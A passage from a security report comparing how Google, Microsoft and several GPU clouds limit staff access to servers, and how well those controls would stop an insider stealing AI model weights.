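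Google also exempts machine-learning code in development from human review before each run, because the code changes too quickly. It uses alternative controls instead but doesn't describe them. This is a bigger worry for Google's own models than for a tenant's, because tenants write and review their own training code. Google often can't apply its review standard to every change that outside developers make to the open-source software it imports.

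For comparison, a change to Amazon's host software needs an author and two reviewers. Google's stated minimum is an author and one reviewer.

### One emergency repair, from request to audit

Beekley and Bird give an example of how the controls work in an emergency. Suppose a data-centre region develops a fault that Google's automation fails to detect, so users' requests keep arriving there. The engineer on call wants to send the traffic elsewhere, but no existing tool does quite what is needed.

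The engineer submits the exact rerouting command and the reason for it. A peer, usually from the same team, reads both and decides whether the engineer may run that command once. The exchange takes about a minute, so requiring a second person causes little delay even during an outage.

Afterwards, anyone auditing the repair can look up who asked, who approved and why. A group that works across Google's product areas reads these records and tells teams where they could have avoided manual work. If the same problem is likely to recur, the engineers file a request for a tool that handles it.

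The same outage might also have taken down the approval system, so the team keeps a "break-glass" procedure that gives an engineer direct access. According to Beekley and Bird, an engineer may use it only if production needs an immediate change, no tool can make that change, the approval system is unavailable, and the engineer has the right to work on the system concerned. Someone from the auditing group asks for the reason after every use. The team rehearses the procedure regularly because people get worse at things they rarely do.

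According to Barrett and colleagues, Google usually has the engineer's own team review uses of emergency access. Close colleagues are well placed to notice when someone repeatedly uses it to reach a system they don't need. A central team looks for outside attackers, whose activity may leave too few signs within any one team to be noticed.

All of this happens after the event, so a thief who used an emergency to reach readable weights could finish copying them long before an auditor arrived. Audits deter employees who expect to keep their jobs much more than they deter an outsider with a stolen account. In an outage, Google's engineers may also use tools that reach customer data directly. Google says they can do this without the customer's approval, although it logs and audits the access and, for supported services, lets the customer see the log.

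### Who can still log in

Most Google staff now have no shell access to production machines or to the programs running on them. The exceptions are narrow, but they matter most for the security of model weights.

A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep shell access because some faults are too complex to handle through a safe proxy, but at least one other authorised person has to approve its use. SREs can also get an emergency login to a machine if they give a justification and another person approves, and Google records the complete session.

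The remaining exception allows one person to log in without approval. Google keeps it for lockouts, in which a fault in the access systems, such as a bad update to the authorisation software, shuts out everyone, including the engineers who would repair the fault. Google generates the SSH keys for these logins through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. It records a complete transcript of any session that uses them.

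Offline storage makes these keys hard to steal remotely, so the threat comes mainly from people who can get to the hardware. Google doesn't state how many people have that access, whether opening the store takes more than one of them, or which machines the keys open. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to allow some kinds of emergency access only from particular rooms with extra physical security. If Google handles the lockout keys the same way, one person would find it difficult to steal and use one. But based on the published description, the lockout key is the only way a Google employee might read a host's memory without anyone else's agreement.

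### How approval can fail

Barrett and colleagues write that requiring a second person's approval has little value if that person cannot in practice refuse. They warn that an engineer may not want to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". They suggest letting the approver refer the matter to a security team afterwards, or having independent staff audit a share of all approvals.

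An attacker can also get around the rule by breaking into workstations. Everyone involved in an approval probably uses the same type of company workstation, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several, then send a request from one and approve it from another without any employee taking part. To prevent this, Google adds a check it calls three-factor authorization, in which the requester must confirm the request on their phone, which is easier to secure than a workstation. This check alone doesn't stop a malicious employee, who can confirm their own request. Combined with a colleague's approval, it means an attacker needs either two dishonest people or a way into the phones as well as the workstations.

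How much an approver knows about what they are approving also varies. Temporary membership in a role can last for most of a day and covers everything the role can do, so the approver mostly judges the person and the stated reason. The same is true of shell access. The second person sees the specific action only in the proxies.

### GPU and TPU hosts

Much of this describes Google's infrastructure in general, and a tenant needs to know whether it applies to the machines that hold model weights. Those machines have GPUs or tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Google's account of its production controls doesn't mention GPUs or TPUs. Its examples of services with the highest level of protection are Filestore and Cloud SQL, which store customers' files and databases, and two internal systems, Borg and Spanner.

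In June 2024 Google wrote that "many other" production services beyond the foundational ones used the highest levels. In the 2026 version, Google changed this to "most" and added that it records justified exceptions in a risk register. Without seeing the register, a tenant can't tell whether a given GPU or TPU service is on it. Google also added that it disables core dumps, the copies of a program's memory that a computer can save after a crash. This helps protect weights, because a core dump from a program that is loading a model could contain them in readable form. The rules on shell access and lockout keys are the same in both versions.

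Google's separate description of its server hardware, updated in September 2024, is more encouraging. It covers chips that verify the firmware of CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, and baseboard management controllers that accept only authenticated, encrypted connections. Google also claims that its staff can't use their credentials to reach the hardware and software beneath customers' virtual machines. This seems to conflict with the existence of approved shells and lockout keys, unless those don't work on the hosts that run customers' machines. Google doesn't explain the apparent conflict.

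The clearest evidence about TPUs comes from Private AI Compute, a service that runs Google's Gemini models on sensitive requests from people's phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the service's TPU machines have no shell access, and no staff can reach user data even in a break-glass emergency. Google hired NCC Group, which had also reviewed Amazon's Nitro design, for a 100-person-day review of the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that the system has two sets of administrative permissions. The broader set allows repairs, but Google told the reviewers that using it requires a fresh installation and that it can't reach data while the service is loaded. The stricter set applies while the service runs. The reviewers found the design of both sets appropriate but did not examine how Google implements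 them. They concluded that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, but that Google as an organisation could still extract the data if it chose to.

This weakens Google's argument for keeping shells, at least on machines that serve models. Engineers who have to reinstall a TPU machine before repairing it can still recover it without seeing what was in its memory. They do lose the evidence of what went wrong, as Amazon's engineers do when they have to reproduce a fault on other hardware. But Google makes the promise to the people whose requests the service handles, and doesn't extend it to the weights, which here are Google's own, or to an AI developer that rents TPUs.

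## Microsoft: temporary access, approved and supervised

Microsoft engineers have no permanent access to the production systems behind Azure, the company's cloud service. Microsoft calls this "zero standing access". An engineer who needs administrative powers has to request them, gets them for a limited task and time, and then loses them automatically. Zero standing access is a weaker promise than Amazon's zero operator access, because Azure engineers can still request administrative powers.

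An engineer with full rights on an Azure host probably has broad access. Microsoft describes a server that runs a hypervisor, the customers' virtual machines and one privileged virtual machine. The privileged machine runs the host operating system, a cut-down version of Windows Server. All disk and network traffic goes through the hypervisor and this host system, much as in the Dom0 design that Amazon dismantled. Weights that a tenant loads from storage without encrypting them itself would pass through software that the engineer controls.

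### How an engineer gets temporary rights

Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* describes how engineers get administrative access. They first apply to join a service team, the group responsible for one part of Azure. They must pass background screening, complete training and get a manager's approval, then repeat the training every year and the screening every two years. The account they receive has no administrative rights, so they must request any they need through an internal tool named Lockbox, which rejects requests outside the engineer's role and sends the rest to an authorised reviewer. Microsoft calls this just-in-time access.

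Like Google's controls, the tool grew out of outages. iTnews' *Microsoft automates cloud access management for engineers* traces it to Raj Rajagopalan, an Office 365 engineer who was assigned the night shift in his first week in early 2010. He and a few developers wanted on-call staff to get higher privileges quickly enough to fix a fault, without exposing customer data.

Engineers must also work from a secure admin workstation, a computer with locked USB ports and only the software the job requires. They connect through gateways that Microsoft monitors. These measures make it harder to steal an engineer's account or carry files away on a USB stick, but they do less to stop an engineer from instructing the host itself to send a file elsewhere.

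Microsoft's accounts differ on whether a second person always takes part. In the overview, access requires a reviewer's approval. In its description of support requests, Microsoft writes that a request "might also include" approval by someone such as a support lead, depending on the rule that applies. If some rules grant access automatically, one engineer could get in alone. Neither account lists the rules, so a tenant cannot tell which ones apply to the hosts that hold its weights. Microsoft lists just-in-time access among the controls that outside auditors covered in their August 2024 reports. Such audits check that a company follows its procedure, not whether a reviewer would recognise a thief's request.

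### Customer Lockbox

Customer Lockbox, an optional service, adds the tenant to the people who must approve access. Suppose an AI developer opens a support ticket because its virtual machine keeps failing. A Microsoft engineer first tries standard tools and the data that Azure generates. If those don't help, the engineer requests elevated rights, and if the work requires direct access to customer data, the request goes to the developer for approval.

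The developer's designated approvers receive an email, open the request in Azure's web portal, read the related support ticket, and approve or deny the request. Approval lasts for the period stated in the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires. Azure records each decision in logs that the developer can read.

This service does well on two of the questions that apply to every path to the weights. A thief inside Microsoft would have to deceive or recruit someone at another company, and the tenant holds a record. The service also covers the places where weights are most likely to be: virtual machines, storage, Azure's Kubernetes service (which runs software across many machines) and Azure's OpenAI service. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analysis, found that most key services support it. Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for training models,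 is not on the published list of supported services.

The tenant has to switch the service on, and its approvers must already hold the right role when a request arrives. Many companies have administrators activate their roles only when they need them. An administrator who activates a role after the request arrives can't approve it.

### Access that Customer Lockbox does not cover

Microsoft names three cases in which it doesn't ask the customer for approval. The first is an emergency outside standard procedures, such as a major outage or a security incident. Microsoft says these are rare and most don't require customer data. The second is accidental exposure. For example, a network engineer who records traffic to trace a fault may also capture some customer data. The third is a legal demand for data, which Microsoft handles separately.

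Microsoft says such work rarely exposes meaningful quantities of data, and it advises customers who want more protection to manage their own encryption keys. Accidental exposure looks harmless if the engineer is honest, but a malicious engineer can choose when and where to record traffic, and might do so while a tenant's servers are loading a model.

A larger gap may be that Customer Lockbox asks for the tenant's approval only when the work requires customer data. Repairing a faulty driver on the host doesn't, but the administrative rights needed for the repair may allow the engineer to read a tenant's memory. To prevent theft, approval would have to depend on what the rights make possible, whatever the stated purpose. Microsoft acknowledges that what an approved engineer can access depends on the service, its configuration and the customer's design. Customers in its sovereignty programme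 can get logs that show when engineers used just-in-time access to their resources, but only after the access has happened.

### Digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used a form of supervised access for nearly ten years. The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but many of the engineers who maintain Azure live in India, China and the European Union. Microsoft therefore hired US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to enter the foreign engineers' commands for them.

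An engineer in China would take a support ticket and meet an escort on a video call. The engineer would briefly describe the job, such as changing a firewall or installing an update, and send the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges every month. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour, required a clearance, and listed technical skills only as preferred.

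An anonymous escort told ProPublica that they trusted the commands not to be malicious but couldn't tell. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort wouldn't know if a script named after a repair tool did something harmful, but he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

Microsoft answered that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that a Microsoft employee in the United States reviewed requests through Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort idea, called the remaining risk minimal because of the audit logs and other safeguards. ProPublica found no confirmed attack through the escorts and noted that one would be difficult to discover.

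### What changed after the report

Within three days of ProPublica's report, Microsoft announced that it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud, ProPublica later wrote. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for other parts of the government. Microsoft suggested that it would stop using engineers in China there too.

In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern about a breach of trust. According to the Defense Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*, the Pentagon also demanded a third-party audit and opened its own investigation into whether the programme had harmed its software. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica obtained the security plan the company had submitted and found that it did not mention China or foreign engineers.

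New Pentagon rules followed in September. ProPublica reports that they bar staff from adversary countries and require escorts to be "technically qualified" in the system they give others access to. The provider's logs must identify the escort and the escorted engineer, and record the commands. In December a defence law made the ban on access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea statutory. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) points out that the ban applies even when a US citizen supervises the work. Escorts may still supervise engineers from other countries.

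The law also required the Pentagon to brief Congress on the changes by 1 June 2026. When ProPublica asked what the investigation had found, the Pentagon said it could not comment. The public record therefore shows that the control was weak, but not whether anyone exploited it.

### What an approver has to see and understand

The escorts saw more than most approvers do, since every command passed through them before it ran, but they lacked the knowledge to judge the commands. A support lead reviewing a request inside Microsoft may understand Azure very well, but approves a period of access before the engineer has typed anything. The tenant's approver in Customer Lockbox sees neither the commands nor the inside of Azure. However, that person knows whether the ticket is genuine and whether the machine holds a valuable model, which an insider's false story might get wrong.

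To stop a malicious command, the same person must be able to read the full script, including anything it downloads, and know the system well enough to judge whether the repair needs it. The system must then run exactly the text that person read. Google comes closer to meeting these conditions where a colleague approves each command. Approval adds little if any of them is missing. The escort system put two people on every job, but a theft would have needed only one conspirator, because the escort would have pasted the command in good faith.

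The Pentagon's demand for qualified escorts addresses the right weakness. US government guidelines already called for technically qualified escorts during maintenance on government premises. The difficulty is cost. Erickson said that when a cloud service itself breaks, only the people who work on it know enough to fix it, and someone who could judge all their commands could almost do the repair alone. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, told ProPublica that the company had rejected hiring US citizens for the work because it would cost too much.

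Judging a command is still easier than writing one, and supervision protects model weights better than most secrets because the weights are so large. A competent escort could miss a subtle weakness planted in a firewall rule, but would probably question a command that sends a terabyte to an unfamiliar address. An engineer who plants the weakness first and returns for the weights later would be much harder to catch.

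Erickson defended the escorts more narrowly, saying they could not prevent bad acts but ensured "a recording and a witness". The anonymous escort expected Microsoft to catch a malicious update, though perhaps not before it did damage. A government department can remove malicious software once it finds it, but an AI developer cannot get stolen weights back, and on a fast link even a short session could be long enough to copy them.

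### Data Guardian

Microsoft has since built live supervision into a commercial product, Data Guardian. *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* introduced it in June 2025 as part of an offer to European customers who worry about foreign control of their data. Staff who live in Europe approve all remote access by Microsoft engineers to the systems that store and process European customers' data, and watch it in real time. A tamper-evident ledger, in which any later change can be detected, records each session. Microsoft applies Data Guardian to Azure, Microsoft 365 and its other commercial cloud services.

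The control took more than a year to reach customers. An undated Microsoft product page listed it as "coming soon". On 20 October 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Microsoft was rolling out oversight of engineers' access by EU partners. The original announcement had assigned this oversight to Microsoft's own employees in Europe. Overseers from a separate company would be harder for a Microsoft insider to recruit and would have less reason than colleagues to approve a request without checking it, though they may know less about Azure.

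Data Guardian improves on just-in-time access because someone watches the session as well as approving it. However, its announcement defines these overseers by where they live, much as the Pentagon's original rule defined escorts by citizenship. Residence matters if the concern is pressure from a foreign government. To stop an engineer who hides a theft inside a repair, the overseer must be able to follow the commands and end the session in time. Data Guardian does not protect weights kept in American data centres.

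### Why Microsoft keeps a way in

Microsoft automates most of the work on its platform, but it expects some maintenance, faults and customer tickets to need an engineer. Every service team must have someone available at all hours. As at Google, some faults are impossible to plan for, and a provider that forbids logins will still face them. During an outage, its staff may improvise, perhaps with a shared password or a management controller that nobody monitors. Microsoft instead gives engineers a session that it logs, records and ends at a set time, which is much safer if people are going to get in anyway.

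Each added check also takes time. Roger Halbheer of Microsoft told Zorz (2026), in the interview *Sovereignty vs. security*, that most organisations underestimate how much speed they lose when they seek more control over their data. A Customer Lockbox request can go unanswered for four days, a delay that an AI company with a broken service could hardly accept.

This is a good argument for keeping some form of access, but it doesn't require the engineer to enter while the weights are there. Azure's management software already restarts customers' virtual machines on healthy servers when it marks a server as failed. Once the old host's memory and disks are clear, an engineer can investigate it with full rights and find nothing to steal. Faults that appear only while the tenant's job is running are harder to handle this way. Amazon accepts the delay of reproducing them elsewhere. Microsoft's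 published procedure lets an engineer work on the live system, where the tenant's protection depends on the people who approve the session.

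## GPU clouds: staff who keep control of the hardware

Amazon, Google and Microsoft restrict their own staff with rules that apply to nearly every tenant. GPU clouds leave more of the decision to the customer, who can have the provider run the whole cluster, rent bare-metal servers and run them itself, or rent a separate room or an entire site. These arrangements differ mainly in who has root access to the servers. In most of them, the provider still controls the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), data processing units (DPUs), network and firmware, which sit beneath the operating system.

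*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which develop some of the most capable models, among these providers' customers.

### The provider runs the cluster

CoreWeave, a well-known GPU cloud, rents out servers through a managed version of Kubernetes. Each server has a single tenant and no hypervisor. CoreWeave manages everything beneath the tenant's programs, including the hardware, the operating system image, the GPU drivers and the Kubernetes control plane, which decides what runs on each server.

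CoreWeave's employees have no standing access to a tenant's cluster and must request it through Teleport, a commercial tool for managing logins. According to CoreWeave's *Support access management*, they can then use kubectl, the command-line program that controls Kubernetes, or log in to the physical server over SSH. The SSH account usually has sudo, which lets the employee run any command as root and so reach readable weights.

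The tenant can require its own approval for each access request, but only if it asks CoreWeave to turn the feature on. The tenant's approvers then get a notification, by default in a shared Slack channel, and can see the employee's reason and the permissions requested. If nobody answers within two hours, the request expires. For tenants without the feature, CoreWeave still requires a time-limited request but doesn't explain who approves the request.

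CoreWeave's approval system is better than Microsoft's Customer Lockbox in one respect. It asks the tenant before any login to the physical server, while Lockbox asks only when the work requires customer data. However, a CoreWeave approval lasts eight hours by default, which is long enough to copy 3.6 TB at 1 Gbit/s, or more than two copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

CoreWeave can also forward every request, approval and denial to the tenant as it happens. It provides the commands the employee typed only on request, with a 24-hour turnaround, so they would be more useful for investigating a theft than for stopping one.

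Kubernetes offers another way onto the servers, because an administrator with full rights over a cluster can normally make any server run a program with root's powers over the machine. CoreWeave's approval feature covers this route. CoreWeave staff must request either a limited viewing role or full administration, and the tenant can refuse. But the published list of covered systems includes only the Kubernetes cluster and the physical servers reached by SSH. It omits the BMCs, the DPUs and the firmware, so even a tenant who approves every login can't tell who may use those.

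Software that CoreWeave installs is another path to a tenant's weights. Tenants choose when to adopt a new operating system image, but CoreWeave moves them off versions that have reached end of life. CoreWeave says its clusters also include CrowdStrike security software by default. Such software usually needs very high privileges to monitor other programs, so tenants would also have to trust CrowdStrike's updates.

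CoreWeave does offer better protection for stored weights. Tenants can supply their own encryption keys for its object storage, which might hold a model's files. A newer service, Remote Key Encryption, keeps the key in a vault that the tenant already runs, where the tenant can cut off access. CoreWeave scheduled a limited release for the last quarter of 2026. Neither service protects the weights once a server has decrypted them to run the model.

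### One company, three levels of access

Lambda, another GPU cloud, sells dedicated clusters at three levels of service, and its documents are unusually clear about what its staff can do at each. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) sets out the differences:

| | Self-managed | Co-managed | Managed Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda's access to the servers | None, unless the tenant grants it for a limited time | Limited access, which the tenant can revoke at any time | Lambda alone administers the servers |
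| Operating system | Tenant patches it and controls the accounts | Lambda helps during agreed maintenance windows | Lambda patches it |
| Records | Tenant's own logging tools | Audit logs of Lambda's actions | Logs and metrics built into the cluster |
| Repairs | Tenant files a ticket, and Lambda takes no action by itself | Lambda follows an agreed procedure | Lambda manages the cluster throughout its life |

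Tenants who buy the most help from Lambda, in the form of managed Kubernetes, also give up the most control. They can't log in to their own servers over SSH, so they can't inspect the operating system to see what Lambda's staff, who can reach the weights, did there.

Lambda says that in its co-managed service it will never act on the cluster without notifying the tenant and getting permission. But its staff still have working access, so a malicious employee could act without doing either. The tenant's protection is its power to revoke this access, which it could use before loading its most valuable model.

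### Nebius and Crusoe: a layer beneath the tenant

Nebius and Crusoe, two more large GPU clouds, rely on virtual machines, according to *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of GPU clouds. Nebius uses them even for tenants who rent all eight GPUs in a server. The virtual machines belong to a Kubernetes cluster that the tenant can use, and Nebius manages that cluster from a second one that only Nebius can access. Crusoe builds everything from virtual machines, including its racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. A tenant can remove every staff account from its virtual machine and still be exposed to whoever administers the hypervisor.

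Under the staff controls Nebius described in 2024, employees reached production systems through a bastion host, a single guarded machine that all logins must pass through, and the company logged and saved every session. Each employee needed a hardware token that kept the login key inside it and required a PIN or fingerprint. Someone in information security had to approve each employee's access rights. These measures make an employee's account very hard to steal, but they do much less to stop employees from misusing their own access, because the approval seems to have covered the right to log in and not each use of it.

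Nebius' later security page, *Security you can rely on*, covers customer isolation, data centres and encryption, but not how staff get access to hosts. A tenant can't tell from it whether the 2024 rules still apply.

Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* lists in detail what the company manages, from the hardware and hypervisor up to the base operating system image. It doesn't mention who at Crusoe can log in to a host, who approves the login or whether the tenant sees a record of it. Crusoe's *Data Processing and Security Terms* include a clause on authorising employees, contractors and subcontractors, but the clause is a legal commitment and doesn't describe a technical control.

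In a June 2026 job advertisement, *Principal Infrastructure Security Engineer*, Crusoe sought an engineer to deploy just-in-time access, eliminate permanent passwords and keys across its infrastructure, harden the administration of BMCs, and make its logs impossible to alter. Crusoe may already have had some of this in place. But a company doesn't usually hire a senior engineer to remove permanent credentials if it has none left, so at least some of Crusoe's systems probably still accepted them.

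### The tenant holds root and the provider holds the board

Lambda installs Ubuntu Linux on the bare-metal servers of a self-managed cluster, with a login key that the tenant supplies. The tenant then has root on all its compute servers and can add or remove accounts. Lambda says that after the handover it keeps no logical access (remote access through software) to the cluster or its data.

A separate management network, firewalled from the servers' ordinary network, links the BMCs, DPUs and power units. Lambda sets the BMC passwords before delivery. Its promise to keep no logical access, read strictly, would cover the BMCs too, but the company doesn't state who holds the passwords after delivery. A tenant would want the contract to cover this.

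Lambda keeps control of two hardware components in its newer product, Bare Metal Instances, which it introduced in 2026, beginning with racks of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. The tenant gets the whole machine with no hypervisor, and can launch it through an API as if it were a virtual machine. To make this possible, Lambda uses the BMC to monitor the hardware and control how the server starts, and the DPU to set up the network, manage storage volumes and present the disk that the server boots from.

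The DPU emulates that boot disk as a local drive and can fetch its contents from elsewhere. Anyone at Lambda who can change the DPU's software could in principle give the server altered start-up files, or read whatever the tenant writes to the disk unencrypted. To guard against this, the tenant can encrypt its files inside its own operating system and hold the key on a machine it controls. Lambda also gives tenants access to the server's Trusted Platform Module, so the tenant can refuse to release the key until the module's signed report looks right. That report may miss a compromised BMC, however.

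Bare metal with a separately held key therefore protects fairly well against a lone employee, who would get only ciphertext by restarting the server through the BMC. The remaining attacks need more skill, though one person might still carry them out: altering firmware, using a BMC or DPU that can read memory directly, or changing the start-up files in a way the tenant's checks miss. The records of BMC and DPU use belong to the provider, so the tenant would have to notice the theft another way, such as by asking why a server restarted.

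### Taking the room or the whole site

Bare metal does not protect a tenant from a technician who opens the server. Lambda's customers can pay for a tight mesh cage that has a ceiling and can extend below the raised floor to the concrete. They can also have a room with solid walls. According to Lambda, the tenant can control the badge reader, install its own cameras, and post its own guards at the door. A Lambda technician who comes to replace a GPU then needs the tenant's permission to enter, and the tenant can have someone watch the repair.

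Lambda warns that local authorities and the data centre's owner may enter the hall where local codes require it. Network links also leave the cage, and it offers armoured cables for them. More importantly, a wall doesn't stop an employee who connects to the management network remotely. If a tenant pays for guards but leaves the BMCs with the provider, this remote route stays open, and it is easier than getting in physically.

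*ChronoScale's $7.5B Odessa deal* (Sean, 2026) describes an AI campus in Odessa, Texas, for a single unnamed frontier lab. The order covers 65 megawatts of GPUs and is worth up to $7.5 billion over six years, although the financing for the GPUs was not yet settled in mid-November. The lab won't share the site with other customers, but ChronoScale and its partner STN will operate it, so the lab will still depend on other companies' staff.

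A tenant that takes a whole site has enough bargaining power to ask for everything, including the BMC passwords and control of the firmware. Some tenants already work this way, at least in part. Lambda reports that the largest AI organisations run their own clouds and want its hardware to fit into them. A developer that takes over all the administration removes the remote access of the provider's staff, but has to hire people to do the same jobs. The risk of a malicious administrator then moves to the developer's own staff, whom it can at least vet and monitor.

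### Why a developer might prefer this to Amazon

The best argument for bare metal is that the tenant can check for itself who can log in. Amazon says nobody can log in to its hosts, but tenants can't inspect the hosts to confirm this. A tenant with root on bare metal can list every account, delete those it doesn't recognise, and record each login on its own systems. If it grants a Lambda engineer access for a repair, it can remove that access immediately afterwards. A developer with a strong security team may well trust its own work more than another company's assurance.

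Bare metal also removes the hypervisor, along with any flaw in it that might expose the weights. This avoids the need to verify a hypervisor, which is useful because Amazon's partly verified one doesn't run on its GPU servers. When one tenant has the entire server, no other tenant can break out of a virtual machine on it.

CoreWeave argues in *Bare Metal Servers* that virtualisation often limits performance and makes it harder to see what the hardware is doing. Lambda says that frontier labs and quantitative traders want hardware that behaves predictably, and direct control of firmware. It adds that companies running models on sensitive data at large scale want no provider software between them and the machine, so that they can check everything the machine has loaded.

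Patel and Nishball objected that virtual machines let a provider replace a broken server faster. CoreWeave has built controllers, described by SemiAnalysis, that find faulty servers and replace them without a request from the tenant. Repairs on bare metal therefore need not be slow, at least at a provider large enough to build such tools.

The argument is weakest below the operating system. A tenant can list the accounts in Linux but not those on a BMC it can't reach. Amazon built a chip that sits between the BMC and the rest of the server, while a GPU cloud that buys standard servers depends on the settings their makers provide. Bare metal also leaves more work to the tenant. Under Lambda's self-managed option, the tenant patches the operating system, configures the firewall and watches the logs, and a small AI company may do this worse than its provider would.

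### What SemiAnalysis found when it tested the providers

Provider documents describe intentions, but between April and July 2026 SemiAnalysis tested what 25 GPU clouds had actually built, using 32 clusters that the providers supplied. Nanos and colleagues looked for outdated software and careless settings. They developed no new attacks, and some of the public descriptions they worked from were more than three years old. Before publishing, they told every provider what they had found and gave each one time to fix the problems.

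The finding most relevant to insiders came from one cluster, where the testers could log in as root on the GPU servers. The provider confirmed that it sets up shared root logins across the cluster and that its own infrastructure key opens every server without a password. Anyone who held or copied that key could, acting alone, have read the weights on any of the machines. The provider said its rush to deliver the machines caused a different fault on the same cluster, so its finished clusters may be more secure.

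The testers' list of common bad designs also includes systems that let a provider's employees gain privileged access to a tenant's logs and dashboards without the tenant's permission. Logs rarely contain weights, but the dashboards the testers saw elsewhere showed project names, the names of running programs, and how much data each directory held, so a thief could use them to find the large files.

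Nanos and colleagues say that these risks are why frontier labs use bare-metal clusters and "generally only give the neocloud operator read-only access" to the labs' own systems. They don't name the labs or describe the access, so this is the judgement of people who talk to many customers, not a measured result. If it is right, the worst findings on managed clusters may not apply to the machines that hold the most valuable models.

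Read-only access limits sabotage well, because an operator who can't change anything can't break a training run or plant a program. But it doesn't prevent theft, which requires only reading. A read-only account that can see only temperatures and error counts is harmless, but one that can open files might expose the entire model. A restriction on the lab's systems also doesn't reduce what the provider can do through a BMC that it controls.

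### Faults that expose tenants to one another

Most of SemiAnalysis's findings concern access by other customers, not staff. Some providers had left the network for BMCs open, so a tenant could use it to see information about other tenants. One monitoring system relied on a single access token to separate customers, and that token gave access to the logs and measurements of every tenant, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

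Two more cases involved InfiniBand, the fast network that joins GPU servers. Providers use numeric keys to divide it among tenants, and the testers found clusters with the keys set wrongly. On one, they could list 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers. On another, they could see 80 machines but couldn't get their own four to exchange test messages.

The most serious case combined several of these mistakes. A provider had put different tenants on shared Kubernetes servers running software more than two years out of date. Nanos and colleagues found a way to run code inside another customer's environment and demonstrated it on a second account they owned. One of the real customers on the same infrastructure sold access to open AI models.

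None of this shows that an employee misused anything, but it matters for weights because an outsider could rent a few servers and do what otherwise takes a job at the provider. An open BMC network, for instance, lets any customer try to attack login pages that only a few staff should see. A developer with its own isolated cluster is much less exposed to these faults, but no better protected from the person who holds the provider's root key.

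### Whom a DPU restrains

Many GPU clouds present the DPU as a security boundary. CoreWeave's security chief argued in 2026 that misconfiguration cannot weaken a boundary built on separate hardware, because the boundary is a property of the silicon. CoreWeave uses DPUs to enforce firewall rules and keep tenants apart without a hypervisor.

SemiAnalysis found that the boundary did depend on a setting at one unnamed provider. In the card's default mode, which NVIDIA calls host-trusted, a server's administrator can reach the card's processor through a private link named RShim. On bare metal that administrator is the tenant, whom the card is supposed to restrain. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and found this link on at least one host. A malicious tenant could use it to install new software on the card, and that software, like altered BMC firmware, could survive the wipe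 between customers.

NVIDIA's zero-trust mode, which Lambda uses for its Bare Metal Instances, closes the link, so the tenant loses access to the DPU while the provider's staff keep theirs. "Zero trust" here means that the provider doesn't trust the tenant. According to NVIDIA, the provider manages the card through the card's own BMC over a separate network, and the card appears to the server as an ordinary network card.

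NVIDIA's software for running a bare-metal cloud, the NCX Infra Controller, follows the same principle. NVIDIA lists "The machine is untrustworthy" first among its design rules. The software manages the BMC usernames and passwords, updates the firmware, turns servers on and off, and installs the operating system on each DPU. It blocks tenants from reaching the BMC over the network or from inside the server. Tenants reach the server's text console through a service that checks whether they are the machine's current owner.

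The provider's engineers have a command-line tool and a debugging interface, and NVIDIA tells them they can log in to a DPU over SSH when a fault isn't obvious. The controller also copies each server's console output into a logging system that operators can search. Weights wouldn't normally appear there, but a password or key printed during start-up might.

This software may still reduce insider risk. If it manages passwords and firmware automatically, fewer people need to know the passwords or work on the servers by hand. It could also support a rule that two people must approve each dangerous command. NVIDIA's overview doesn't describe such a rule, so a provider would have to add one.

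### NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds

NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of its 2026 requirements for companies that build AI clouds on its hardware, contains several security rules that would limit staff indirectly. Providers must put the BMCs on a restricted network, block access from the internet and general corporate networks, and let administrators in only through a hardened bastion. Every administrative interface needs multi-factor authentication. An open BMC network of the kind SemiAnalysis found would break these rules.

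The requirements would stop a salesperson's infected laptop or an employee with no reason to use the management network, but not an engineer whose job includes using the bastion. They don't require a second person to approve the engineer's session, the tenant to consent, or the access to expire.

NVIDIA's logging rules also favour the provider. The provider must log administrative actions and keep the logs for at least 30 days, where authorised platform operators can read them, but it doesn't have to show them to the tenant. Thirty days is also short if a developer learns of a theft only when its model turns up elsewhere.

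Providers must also encrypt stored data with self-encrypting drives, which helps only against someone who carries a drive away. They must encrypt traffic between servers, which would make it harder for anyone who controls a switch to copy a model as it loads. This is stricter than Lambda's practice in 2025, when storage traffic inside a cluster was unencrypted by default. Between tenants, providers must erase the drives and memory and reset the start-up firmware settings.

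NVIDIA also asks for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside firm checks a provider's controls. Lambda and CoreWeave have both had one.

### The current ratings

On 23 September 2026, SemiAnalysis followed its security article with a complete new rating, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which reviewed 77 providers and gave medals to 19. CoreWeave and Nebius share the top tier, Platinum. Oracle and Google Cloud are rated Gold, Azure and Lambda are rated Silver, and Crusoe fell to Bronze.

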